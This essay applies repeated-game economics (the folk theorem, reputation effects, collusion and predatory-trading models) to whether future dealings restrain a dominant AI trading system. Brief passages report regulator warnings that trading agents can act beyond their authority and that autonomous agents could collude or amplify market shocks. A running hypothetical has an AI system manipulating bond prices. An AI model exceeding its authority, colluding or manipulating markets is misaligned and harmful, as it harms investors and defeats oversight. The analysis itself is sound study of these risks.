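# Do reputation and repeated dealings restrain a dominant AI trader?

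## How future dealings can discipline a trader, and what dominance means

A trader who cheats a customer today may lose that customer's business tomorrow. Economists have long used this to explain why people in markets often keep their word even when no court or regulator is watching. A good reputation earns money, and cheating puts that reputation at risk. The explanation works best where each side needs the other. AI traders could grow much larger than the parties they trade with, and whether the explanation still holds for them is an open question.

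Suppose an AI system handles a third of the trading in a corporate bond market. A pension fund asks it for a price on a large block of bonds that the fund has to sell. The system could quote honestly and earn its usual margin. Or it could first sell some of its own bonds to push the price down, then buy the fund's block at the lower price. The fund will have more bonds to sell next month, and if it has worked out what happened, it can go to another dealer or warn other funds. The system therefore has to weigh a gain now against the business it could lose later. Most people would expect a small dealer to quote honestly to keep that business. But a fund dealing with a system this large may have nowhere else to go, may never find out what happened, or may be too small for the loss of its business to matter.

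Opinions divide roughly three ways. Some people argue that future business restrains even a dominant trader (one much larger than its counterparties, the parties it trades with), because it has the most to lose. Others argue that dominance removes the restraint, because the counterparties would lose too much by refusing to trade. A third view is that counterparties can restrain such a trader only by acting together, through an exchange, a regulator or a boycott. Much of the disagreement is about the size of a few quantities from the theory of repeated games.

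### Repeated games and the folk theorem

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and each can respond to what the others did before. A single round is often a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. Rasmusen's (2005) textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates this with two players who earn 5 each per round if they cooperate. A player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 10 in that round, but if both cheat, both earn nothing.

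Suppose each player follows a trigger strategy, cooperating until someone cheats and then withdrawing cooperation. In the harshest version, the "grim" strategy, cooperation never resumes. A player who cheats gets 10 instead of 5 today, then nothing instead of 5 in every later round. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a unit of profit next round. It lies between 0 and 1 and is near 1 for a patient player. Rasmusen calculates that with these payoffs, cooperation holds as long as δ is at least 0.5. Cheating is profitable only for a player who values next round's dollar at less than 50 cents today, and few businesses are that impatient.

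The argument requires an open-ended future. If both players know that round 20 is the last, both will cheat in round 20, so neither has anything to protect in round 19, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rasmusen points out that a constant chance of the game stopping undermines the argument much less, because the players never know that a round is the last. It works like a somewhat lower δ. The distinction could matter for an AI trader whose owner has announced the date a new version will replace it.

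Economists knew that repetition could support many outcomes before anyone could say who had first shown it, so the result became known as the "folk theorem". Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible set of average earnings that gives each of them more than its reservation value, or minimax payoff. This is what a player earns by responding as well as it can when the others choose their actions to keep its earnings as low as possible.

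Much of the proof deals with the fact that punishing someone usually hurts the punisher too. A pension fund that boycotts the biggest dealer in the market gets worse prices for its own bonds, so it may prefer to keep trading with that dealer. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both respond to any cheating by holding down each other's earnings for a set number of rounds, then go back to cooperating. If either player shirks its part in the punishment, the punishment starts again. With three or more players, the group must also be able to reward those who did the punishing. This requires, roughly, that the players' earnings can move separately, so that the group can favour one member without favouring all of them equally.

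Under the theorem, patient players can sustain permanent honesty, but they can also sustain permanent cheating. Rasmusen concludes that there is little point in showing that some behaviour is an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, because almost any behaviour is. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that future business can restrain a trader, but not that it will. They also assumed that every player is in the game for the long run, so a large trader that meets a stream of small, one-off customers needs a different version of the result.

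### When honesty pays

For one trader deciding whether to cheat, the theory comes down to four quantities:

- G, the one-time gain: the extra profit from cheating once.
- L, the lost future profit: what the trader forgoes in each later period once others respond.
- q, the probability of sanction: the chance that someone notices the cheating, attributes it to the trader and responds.
- δ, the discount factor.

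Honesty pays when

**G ≤ q × δ/(1−δ) × L**

Multiplying a loss that recurs every period by δ/(1−δ) gives its total value today. Suppose the bond-trading system would lose $10 million a year for good if the funds stopped dealing with it, and that its owner values next year's dollar at 95 cents. The first year's loss is worth $9.5 million today, the second about $9 million, the third about $8.6 million, and all the future losses together add up to $190 million. If the funds always discover and punish cheating, the system should not cheat for a gain of less than that. If they discover and punish it one time in ten, the limit drops to $19 million.

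The table gives the largest gain, in millions of dollars, that the prospect of future business can outweigh when L is 10.

| δ | Others punish every cheat (q = 1) | One in two (q = 0.5) | One in ten (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 495 | 99 |

Patience can make up for poor detection, but only if the trader is very patient. If only one act of cheating in ten meets a response, δ would have to rise from 0.95 to about 0.995 to bring the limit back to $190 million.

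Rasmusen's example is the special case in which G and L are both 5 and q is 1. The inequality then holds exactly when δ is at least 0.5.

The formula makes some strong simplifications, including that the trader has only one chance to cheat. Suppose instead that it can cheat every year until the funds respond, with the same gain and odds each time. The threshold stays the same, but cheating above it becomes more profitable. At q = 0.1, a cheat worth $25 million leaves the trader $6 million ahead if it cheats once, and about $41 million ahead if it continues until the funds catch it. A trader that can choose when to cheat is harder to restrain, because it may deal honestly for years and then cheat in the one week when G is exceptionally large.

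The calculation also assumes that the punishment lasts for ever, but customers often come back. If the funds stay away for ten years and then return, the loss shrinks from $190 million to about $76 million, or to less than $8 million if they also catch only one cheat in ten. The relationship may also end for reasons other than cheating. A one-in-twenty chance each year that the market closes or the system goes out of service would cut the original $190 million to about $93 million.

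### Three senses of dominance

"Dominant" can mean that a trader trades in large volume, can move prices, or can do without other traders. A trader can have one of these traits without the rest, though people tend to conflate them and a very large AI trader might have all three.

An electronic market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell all day and earns the small difference between the two prices. It may take part in a large share of all the trades in a stock, but it has little power beyond that volume. Its purchases and sales nearly cancel out, so they leave the price roughly where it was, and the brokers it depends on can send their orders to a competitor the same day.

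The Hunt brothers had a great deal of power over the price of silver but depended on their lenders from week to week. In 1979 and early 1980, these Texan oil heirs bought so much silver that they helped drive the price from about $6 an ounce to nearly $50. They had bought much of it with borrowed money, and when the price fell in March 1980, they could not meet their brokers' demands for cash and their position collapsed.

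A small college endowment that owns its bonds outright, owes nothing and has no bills falling due can do without other traders. It seldom trades, and its trades don't move prices. If every dealer refused to deal with it for a year, it would collect its interest and wait.

Each kind of dominance affects the inequality differently. Volume tends to raise both sides. A trader with ten times the business may gain ten times as much from cheating and lose ten times as much afterwards, in which case its size doesn't change whether the inequality holds. Power over prices mainly raises G, because a trader that can shift a price can profit on every holding whose value depends on that price.

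The ability to do without others lowers L, because the others can take away only the difference between what the trader earns by dealing honestly and its reservation value, which is what it would still earn if they all turned against it. In the worked example that difference was $10 million a year. If the system could recover $8 million of it by trading elsewhere, L would be $2 million a year, and the limit would fall from $190 million to $38 million with certain punishment and from $19 million to $3.8 million with punishment one time in ten. Of the three senses of dominance, this one weakens the case for restraint most directly, and market share is a poor guide to it.

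### Kinds of cheating

Some cheating breaks a promise to a particular counterparty, as when a seller fails to deliver. Market manipulation, which can harm anyone who relies on the price, means trading or placing orders to create a false price or a false impression of supply and demand. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders it intends to cancel before they trade, so that others see false demand or supply and the price moves. In marking the close, a trader buys or sells in the last moments of a session to shift the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings and which is often used to settle other contracts.

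The form of misconduct affects q. A buyer whose bonds never arrive knows it and knows whom to blame, but a trader who sold at a slightly worse price because of a spoofed order will probably never learn that anything was wrong. A cancelled order does not by itself reveal spoofing, because honest traders cancel orders all the time.

### How far AI systems trade on their own account

Computers have long placed a large share of the orders on major exchanges, mostly under rules that people wrote. AI agents that decide for themselves what to buy and sell are much rarer. The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 answered the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% used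 agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions. Just 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, or expected to within a year. The sample is small and the firms reported on themselves, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the gap between 80% and 2% is too wide to be sampling error.

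Reports from the large trading houses fit this. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times article. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported that nearly half of the capital-markets firms in another survey had generative AI in production. Human traders think agentic traders are a long way off because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. The traders have an obvious interest in that answer, but they did include relationships, which amount to repeated dealings, among the things that would be hard for an agent to replace.

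Small investors have gone further than the banks. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists the American platforms that opened customers' accounts to AI agents between March and July 2026, including Public, Robinhood, Coinbase and SoFi. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) explains that agents at Coinbase work within limits the user sets. It also reports a warning from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, that trading agents can act beyond their authority. Each account is tiny, but thousands may run on the same model. Seven members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 that agents with similar training could converge on the same trades. If that happened, one model could account for a large volume of trading even if no single customer did.

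The lawmakers also asked who answers for an agent's conduct. Finder notes that Robinhood treats the agents as third-party tools and states that it does not control, supervise or audit them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, has taken up a related problem. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), institutions will have to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. Both concerns matter for q, because a counterparty cannot punish cheating that it cannot attribute to anyone.

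Regulators are worried about AI trading that is not yet in wide use. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned in 2024 that trading networks built to maximise profit might learn the value of amplifying a shock, according to the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow (2024). In November 2026 he warned about collusion among autonomous agents (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, has said that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human check on every action is unlikely to be realistic (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission scheduled a forum discussion in October on whether and how its rules apply to such agents (EconoTimes, 2026, *CFTC Panel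 to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*).

The Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, so there is little real trading to study. The Bank has therefore joined the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which Business Quarter describes as simulated markets where AI agents act as portfolio managers.

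## The case that future business restrains a dominant trader

A dominant trader expects to stay in its market for a long time and usually has more business there than anyone else, so optimists conclude that it has the most reason to deal honestly. Economists have supported this view with a theory of how fast a patient trader can win small customers' trust, an account of the extra profit that trust brings, and an argument about who suffers when a market deteriorates. This work supports stronger conclusions about what the large trader earns than about how it treats the people it trades with.

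### How a patient trader earns trust

Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem assumes long-run players, but a dominant trader's customers are often short-run players, who care only about the current deal or are too small for their choices to change what happens later. A small pension fund with one block of bonds to sell will not turn down a good price today to punish the dealer offering it.

*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) uses a game in which a firm decides how much effort to put into its product while each customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap version. The same payoffs fit the bond-trading system, which can quote honestly or shade the price against the fund, while the fund can bring it the whole block or only a small lot. Each cell lists the system's earnings first and the fund's second.

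| | Fund brings the whole block | Fund sells a small lot |
|---|---|---|
| System quotes honestly | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| System shades the price | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the fund does, the system earns 1 more by shading the price. If they met only once, the fund would expect this and sell only a small lot, and each would earn 1. If they traded the whole block at an honest price, the fund would earn 2 and the system 3. The fund expects to gain by bringing the whole block if it thinks an honest quote is more likely than not.

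In the repeated game, G is 1 (the system earns 3 instead of 2 by cheating once) and L is also 1 (it earns 1 instead of 2 afterwards), so honesty can last if δ is at least 0.5, but it is not certain to. Mailath notes that even at those values of δ, the system's average earnings can settle anywhere from 1 to 2, depending on what the players expect of each other.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, narrowed this range by assuming some doubt about the trader's type. If the funds can see all past quotes and think there is even a slight chance that the system always quotes honestly, whatever it could gain by cheating, then in every equilibrium a patient enough system earns nearly its commitment payoff or more. The commitment payoff is what the system could earn by publicly binding itself to one course of action, which here is 2.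 Such doubt is plausible for an AI system, because its developers could have built it to always quote honestly and a fund would struggle to rule that out.

*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the proof in a few lines. It counts how often honest conduct can surprise the funds. If the funds start with a 1% belief that the system is the always-honest kind, a fund holds back only in rounds when it puts the chance of an honest quote at one half or less. An always-honest system is certain to quote honestly, so when the funds see an honest quote in such a round, their belief at least doubles by Bayes' rule. Six doublings can take it from 1% to 64%, but a seventh would take it past 100%, so a system that keeps quoting honestly faces at most six rounds of distrust. In general, the limit is the logarithm of the starting belief divided by the logarithm of the threshold, which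 is 6.64 here.

The funds will bring the whole block if they expect an honest quote next time, even if they aren't convinced that the system is the kind that is always honest.

In the worst case, the six rounds all come at the start and the system earns nothing in them. If the owner values next year's dollar at 95 cents, the system still gets about 97% of its commitment payoff when a round is a month, but 74% when a round is a year, so frequent dealing helps a lot. The starting belief matters little, since a belief of one in a million raises the limit only from six rounds to 19. The threshold matters more, since funds that insist on 90% confidence could hold back for 43 rounds.

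Mailath explains that the result still holds when customers observe conduct imperfectly, as they usually do. Suppose that honest effort leads to a good outcome 90% of the time and poor effort 40% of the time, and that customers see only the outcome. If customers have no doubt about the firm's character, it can average at most 1.8, because they have to hold back after some bad outcomes that were only bad luck. If they do have some doubt, a patient firm can again count on nearly 2.

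The result weakens or fails in two situations. Levine and Fudenberg point out that it needs modifying when different strategies can look the same from outside. If the funds refuse to deal with the system at all, they never see how it would have treated them, so an honest system cannot show that it is honest. (In the table, the fund always sells at least a small lot, so it learns something.) The second situation is when the customer also plans far ahead. As Wolitzky explains, such a customer can suspect that the trader will behave well only until the customer starts to trust it, and no number of honest quotes on small lots can rule that out. The theorem therefore fits a dominant trader with many small customers better than it fits two large traders dealing with each other.

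### Customers who will not pay to punish

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) shows how the folk theorem changes when some players care only about the current round. The only possible outcomes are then those in which each short-run player does what is best for them in that round, given what they expect the long-run player to do.

Short-run players won't punish at their own expense, which limits how hard they can punish. In one of the paper's examples, the short-run player has an action that would push the long-run player's earnings down to −2. But that action always leaves the short-run player worse off than the alternatives would, so the short-run player never takes it, and the long-run player can count on at least 0. The reservation value is therefore higher and L is smaller. Small funds acting separately will still sell smaller lots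 to a system they expect to cheat, because doing so is in their own interest, and in the bond game this is enough to support honesty.

The constraint also limits the most the trader can earn. The system in the table could do better than permanent honesty if it could credibly promise to quote honestly just over half the time, at random. The funds would still bring the whole block, and the system would average almost 2.5. But the funds see only the quotes and cannot check how they were randomized, so a system that cheated more often than promised could always attribute the extra cheating to chance.

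The system will quote honestly only if honest quotes earn as much in the long run as shaded ones. Each shaded quote must therefore lead to enough lost business to cancel the extra profit, so the system's average cannot rise above the 2 it earns in an honest round. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that, in general, a long-run player that randomises can average no more than it would get from the least profitable action in its mix. In their numerical example, the best possible average falls from 3 to 2, and extra patience does not raise it back to 3 as long as the player discounts the future at all.

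Occasional cheating earns the trader nothing on balance, which looks like good news for the optimists. But the authors add in their closing remarks that a small doubt about the trader's character can remove the cap. If customers think the trader might be the kind that is honest half the time by design, a very patient trader can approach the 3. By the same reasoning, the bond-trading system could approach 2.5, and its most valuable reputation would be for being honest just often enough to keep the funds coming.

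### The profit that only honest sellers keep

The prospect of losing future business restrains a trader only if that business is worth having. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) assumed that no court enforces promises, that sellers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that every customer hears about every cheat by the next period, which makes detection perfect (q is 1). Even so, they found that sellers in a perfectly competitive market would always cheat on any quality that buyers cannot check in advance. The price in such a market only just covers the cost of an honest product, so a seller who loses all its customers loses nothing (L is zero).

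Honest trade requires a price above cost and a seller who would lose that margin by cheating. Klein and Leffler call the margin a kind of "protection money" that customers pay.

In the working paper *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980; revised version 1983), Shapiro calculated how large the margin must be to keep a seller honest. It equals the interest rate per period multiplied by what the seller saves by cheating. Suppose handling an order properly costs a dealer $100, handling it badly costs $80, and the interest rate is 5% a period. The margin must be at least $1, so the honest price is $101. If customers take four periods to notice poor handling, the margin rises to a little over $4. If they notice poor handling only one time in ten, the margin rises to $10.

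Shapiro's rule is the inequality from the previous section in another form. The saving is G, the margin is L, and dividing by the interest rate is the same as multiplying by δ/(1−δ).

Size can strengthen the restraint from future business. A dominant trader often earns more than a competitive margin, which gives it something to lose. Klein and Leffler argue that when information spreads poorly among customers, a large seller gains less from cheating, because two customers who talk to each other are more likely to have both dealt with it. If one system handles a third of the market, for example, two fund managers who talk may well discover that it gave them both slightly worse prices. Rasmusen (2012) found that a firm can use its reputation in one product to assure customers of another product's quality, but only if it has a monopoly in at least one of them. Such a firm may be able to promise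 quality credibly at a lower price than its competitors can.

A trader also has more reason to keep its customers if its assets would lose value without them. In Klein and Leffler's account, competition leads sellers to invest their margins in such assets, for example a brand name or a carpet cut to fit one shop, and these work like collateral. An AI trader may have less of this collateral than a bank does. If its software would trade equally well in another market or under another owner's name, the software would keep much of its value even if the trader lost its customers.

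An AI trader's speed could also matter. In Klein and Leffler's model, a high enough margin deters cheating only if there is a limit on how far a seller can expand while it cheats. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra sales must stay below about 20 times the seller's normal output, which hardly any manufacturer would exceed. Software that can multiply its orders within a day comes closer to exceeding that limit, although it still needs money and willing counterparties.

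None of this restrains a dealer that would go on earning the same margin after everyone knew what it had done.

### Bearing a large share of the damage

Klein and Leffler also assume that customers know who sold them what. They note that otherwise the loss from a bad product falls on every firm in the industry, so each has little reason to keep quality up. Much electronic trading does not meet this assumption, because buyers and sellers on an exchange usually do not know each other's names. Investors who keep getting poor prices cannot punish the trader responsible, but they can leave the market.

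The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason why size would still help. The larger someone's stake in a society, the more of the damage they bear if they plunder it. Olson called a large stake an "encompassing interest". His best-known example is a bandit who settles down to rule the people he used to rob. The bandit now lives on a share of what they produce, so he gains by leaving them enough to go on producing, and even by protecting them from other bandits.

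Suppose that manipulation in the bond market drives away enough investors to cost dealers a combined $30 million a year. A dealer with 1% of the business loses $0.3 million a year, worth $5.7 million today when δ is 0.95. The AI system, with a third of the business, loses $10 million a year, worth $190 million today. These losses occur even if nobody identifies the culprit, because investors only have to notice that the market treats them badly. Olson's argument is therefore especially useful where q is low.

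The restraint is far from complete. Olson's settled bandit is better for his subjects than a roving one, but he still sets taxes at whatever level brings him the most. Similarly, a trader that bears a third of the damage will still take $10 million for itself if the total damage is less than $30 million. It also bears a third of only the dealers' losses. The losses of pension savers who sold at false prices don't reduce its profit at all.

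### Who gains from the large trader's reputation

The main objection to the optimistic view is that the theory guarantees the large trader's earnings but guarantees much less for its customers. Wolitzky notes that Levine and Fudenberg's result does not imply that the trader will always be honest. The trader could earn its commitment payoff by always being honest, so it must earn at least about that much in equilibrium, but it may do so by other means.

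Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, calculated how much dishonesty this allows. They used the same set-up, in which a patient player faces a series of short-run opponents and there is a small chance that the patient player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. They found that the share of rounds, weighted towards earlier ones, in which a very patient player takes that action can be anything from a certain minimum to 100%.

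For the bond game, their formula implies that the system quotes honestly in at least one third of rounds. In the equilibrium with the least honesty, the funds bring whole blocks in two thirds of the rounds, and the system quotes honestly in half of those. In the remaining third, the funds expect the system to shade its prices, sell small lots, and turn out to be right. The system averages 2.5 in the rounds when the funds trust it and 1 in the others. Its overall average is 2, exactly what it would earn by never cheating, so its reputation is worth just as much to it in both cases. The funds average about 1.33, less than half of the 3 they would have earned under constant honesty.

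More demanding customers take longer to win over, as the 43 rounds showed, but the trader has to be more honest with them. If the funds in this example would bring whole blocks only when they were 90% confident of an honest quote, the minimum would rise from one third to 82%. If they would accept a one in ten chance of an honest quote, the minimum would fall to about 5%. Li and Pei suggest that a policymaker could raise the minimum by subsidising the customers' cheaper alternative, because customers with a better alternative ask for more before they trust anyone. The trader's reputation does little for a fund with nowhere else to sell its bonds.

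Li and Pei's taxation example, which is close to Olson's settled bandit, shows that a ruler with a large stake and a long future can still plunder a good deal. The government wants citizens to invest but is tempted to seize everything once they have. Suppose the normal tax takes 30% of the return and investing costs half of the return. The government could then choose to seize everything in as many as 57% of rounds and still collect as much on average as it would by always charging the normal tax. In most of those rounds (40% of the total), nobody has invested, so there is nothing to take. In the other 17%, the citizens lose what they put in.

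Good reputations can also wear out. Mailath describes a result he proved with Martin Cripps and Larry Samuelson for markets where customers see only noisy signs of what a firm did. After a long good record, customers put a bad outcome down to chance, so the firm can cheat a little with almost no harm to its reputation. It does so now and then, and customers eventually work out what kind of firm it is. For a patient firm this may take so long that its total earnings barely fall, but later customers get less protection than earlier ones. Wolitzky describes a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which customers remember only a limited number of past periods. The trader behaves well until customers forget its last offence, and then cheats again.

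In theory, reputation restrains a trader for longer if customers think its character might change at any time, because they never finish learning what it is like. Regular updates to an AI system could have this effect, though customers might also decide that they can't use the old version's record to judge the new one.

### When the valuable reputation is for toughness

Sometimes a commitment other than honesty is more profitable. In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, used reputation to explain why an established company might fight price wars that lose it money.

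In the version that Wolitzky teaches, a chain store faces possible competitors in one town after another. If a competitor enters and the store fights, both lose 1. If the store gives way, it earns nothing and the competitor makes a profit. The store does best when the competitor stays out. If everyone knew which town was last and that the store cared only about profit, the store would give way in the last town, and so in every town before it. But if competitors think there is a small chance that the store always fights, even a store that cares only about profit will fight any early entrant to keep that belief alive. Competitors foresee this and stay out until the last few towns. If a competitor would gain as much from peaceful entry as it would lose in a fight, and competitors initially put the chance that the store always fights at 1%, entry becomes possible only in roughly the last seven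 towns, whether there are 20 towns or 1,000.

The arithmetic is the same as for the honest bond dealer. A dominant dealer could build a reputation for retaliation by undercutting every new dealer until it left the market, or by quoting terrible prices to any fund that had tried a competitor. Once other dealers and funds believed the threat, the dominant dealer would seldom have to carry it out. Patience and a long future would make the bullying more effective.

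Li and Pei found that a small subsidy for new entrants increases how often the established firm must fight to keep them out. The firm loses its reason to fight only if the subsidy is large enough to make entry worthwhile whatever the firm does.

A dominant trader can profit from a reputation for honesty or for toughness, depending on how it wants others to respond. Honesty is profitable when the trader benefits from people bringing it business, such as larger orders, assets to look after, or bonds that only it can value. Customers must also be able to judge afterwards how the trader treated them, and to take their business elsewhere. Much of the trade between dealers and their regular clients meets these conditions. A trader profits from a reputation for toughness when it benefits from competitors staying away or from clients no longer asking other dealers for prices. One firm can have both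 reputations, treating its clients scrupulously while it drives out its rivals.

On an anonymous exchange, neither kind of reputation has much effect, because the people who lose money to a spoofer never chose to deal with it and can avoid it only by leaving the market. The only future business the spoofer risks there is its own share of whatever business the market loses.

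## The case that dominance removes the restraint

Pessimists count only the losses that counterparties can impose on a large trader, whereas optimists count everything it could lose. When there are many small counterparties acting separately, each can impose very little. Pessimists also argue that a trader with deep reserves seldom needs anyone's goodwill. The most precise version of this second argument comes from a model of how large traders treat each other when one of them has to sell quickly.

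### What small counterparties can withhold

Suppose the bond-trading system earns its $10 million a year from 200 pension funds, or $50,000 from each. If δ is 0.95, one fund's future business is worth $950,000 today. Suppose the system can also make $5 million by marking the close to raise the value of its bonds. If one fund leaves because it lost money, the system is still about $4 million ahead. At least six funds would have to leave for the manipulation to lose money overall. With ten times as many bonds, the system would make $50 million from the same false price, and 53 funds would have to leave.

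G grows with the system's holdings, while each fund's threat stays the same size. Taking on more funds would raise the total the system could lose, but no single fund would gain any power over it.

Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, found a similar pattern among sellers who keep prices high by mutual understanding and cheat by undercutting each other. Suppose buyers want 100 units and will pay up to $1 for each, production costs nothing, and the sellers can make 125 units in total. They divide sales in proportion to capacity, so a seller that can make 75 units sells 60. By undercutting slightly, it can sell all 75, so G is $15. The worst the other sellers can do in return is sell all 50 units they can make. The large seller can still sell the remaining 50 at $1 each, so L is only $10.

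If the large seller can make 100 units and the others 25, G rises to $20 and L falls to $5. The large seller needs a δ of at least 0.8 to keep to the understanding, up from 0.6. In both cases the minimum δ equals the large seller's share of total capacity. Compte and colleagues proved this for any number of sellers with constant market shares, provided the smaller ones cannot supply the whole market. If they can, the large seller's size no longer protects it, because they can take away all its profit.

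Customers would welcome the price cut in this example, so it is a poor guide to who gets hurt. But a market with sellers of unequal size is not necessarily good for customers. Garrod and Olczak (2017) studied sellers who see only their own sales and prices, and also found that equal size makes collusion easier. However, they found that when demand fluctuates enough, equal-sized sellers who collude charge less on average than unequal sellers who compete.

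### A forced sale with another dealer watching

In *Episodic liquidity crises*, Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan (2007) tried to explain why selling occasionally becomes difficult in markets where it is usually easy. They proposed that large traders normally refrain from exploiting another large trader who has to sell quickly, but occasionally stop refraining.

In their model, the price of an asset is

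**P = U + γX + λY**

U is the value traders expect the asset's future dividends to have. X is the large traders' combined holding of the asset, and Y is the speed at which they are buying, which is negative when they sell. γ measures permanent price impact, which lasts after the trading stops, and λ measures temporary impact, which depends on how fast they trade and disappears when they stop.

Suppose a dealer has to sell one million bonds by the end of the day. The price starts at $100, and selling the block will permanently lower it by $6, with very little temporary impact. If nobody interferes, the dealer does best by selling at a steady pace. The price falls from $100 to $94, and the dealer gets an average of $97 per bond.

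Now suppose a second dealer finds out. It has no need to trade, but it immediately sells 500,000 bonds. The first dealer, trying not to be last, also rushes to sell 500,000. Each gets about $96 per bond on average, and the price soon falls to $94. Late in the day, the second dealer buys back its 500,000 bonds at that price while the first dealer sells the rest of its block.

The first dealer has averaged $95 a bond instead of $97, which costs it $2 million. The second dealer has made $1 million of that, and the other $1 million goes to the investors who bought during the rush and paid $96 on average instead of $97.

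This is predatory trading, in which a trader exploits or provokes another's forced sale or purchase. Carlin and colleagues found that the predator always gains less than the victim loses: between half and four fifths as much, depending on the mix of permanent and temporary impact. The dealers as a group therefore lose by preying on each other, and would do better if each left the other alone. (In the earlier model by Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, the two amounts are equal, so a truce would gain them nothing.)

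Some evidence suggests that traders treat regular partners better. Carlin and colleagues cite a study of stocks that moved to a new spot on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. Brokers who moved with a stock, and so kept working with the same dealer, paid less to trade it than others did. In 2004, rival bond houses accused Citigroup of breaking an unspoken agreement not to flood the European government bond market.

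Traders can also profit from someone else's need to trade without predation, though. In *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015) studied the predictable trades that crude oil funds make when they roll over their futures contracts. On balance, the evidence favoured the view that large traders take the other side of these trades when prices recover quickly, instead of trading ahead of the funds. The funds still paid about 3% a year in trading costs because they had so much to trade.

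### What a truce is worth to each dealer

Suppose the two dealers face the same situation every period. The first has a chance p₁ of having to sell a block, and the second has a chance p₂. They keep a truce under the grim strategy, so a single breach ends it forever. Each dealer always knows what the other has done, so q is 1.

In the example, G is the $1 million that a dealer makes by preying on the other once. L depends on how often each of them needs to sell:

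- When the first dealer has to sell, the truce saves it $2 million. (This is also true if both have to sell at once, because the truce stops them from racing each other.)
- When only the second dealer has to sell, the truce costs the first dealer the $1 million it could have made.

On average, then, the truce is worth 2p₁ − (1 − p₁)p₂ to the first dealer, in millions of dollars per period. Putting this into the inequality from the first section gives the condition for the first dealer to keep the truce:

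**δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂)**

This is Carlin and colleagues' condition when temporary impact vanishes. The second dealer's condition is the same with p₁ and p₂ swapped, and the truce lasts only if both conditions hold.

| p₁ | p₂ | L for the first dealer | Minimum δ, first dealer | Minimum δ, second dealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $750,000 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | $110,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
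| 0.05 | 0.5 | −$375,000 | none | 0.51 |

Even fairly impatient dealers will spare each other when each has to sell half the time, but they need more patience when each has to sell only one time in ten, because a dealer that gives up $1 million today may wait a long time for the favour to be returned. The patience required is still modest, because the periods in the model are short, perhaps a day or a week, and a business that valued next week's dollar at 90 cents would be extraordinarily impatient.

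In the third case, patience makes no difference. The first dealer hardly ever has to sell, so under a truce it would give up $1 million in nearly half of all periods and get $2 million back in one period out of 20. L is negative, so the first dealer would be better off if both sides preyed on each other forever than if they kept the truce. The second dealer would gladly keep the truce but has no threat that would deter the first.

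Even if forced sales are rare and both dealers are extremely patient, the restraint holds only if the dealer that is forced to sell less often is forced to sell at least half as often as the other. When most of the price impact is temporary, predators keep more of what their victims lose, and the minimum rises to four fifths.

### Which trader breaks the truce

Carlin and colleagues apply this to dealers who trade for outside clients. If dealers with more clients have to move large blocks more often, a dealer's market share determines how much it needs the others' restraint. In their example, the two dealers' chances of a forced trade add up to 0.5, and cooperation becomes impossible once one dealer has more than about 64% of the market. Under their formula, the limit for the same total ranges from about 57% to 70%, depending on the type of price impact.

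The smaller dealer breaks the truce, not the one with 64% of the market. The larger dealer always has blocks to sell, so it depends on its rival's restraint, which the smaller dealer rarely needs in return. Carlin and colleagues suggest that the larger dealer might even let its rival win some of its clients, so that the rival has a reason to cooperate again.

In Compte and colleagues' model, by contrast, the largest seller is the hardest to restrain. Madio's *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm* likewise found that a small firm with limited capacity has little reason to cheat. In both Compte and colleagues' model and the dealer model, the party most tempted to cheat is the one that loses least when the others stop cooperating. The large seller loses little because its rivals can't replace it, and the small dealer loses little because it seldom has anything urgent to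 sell.

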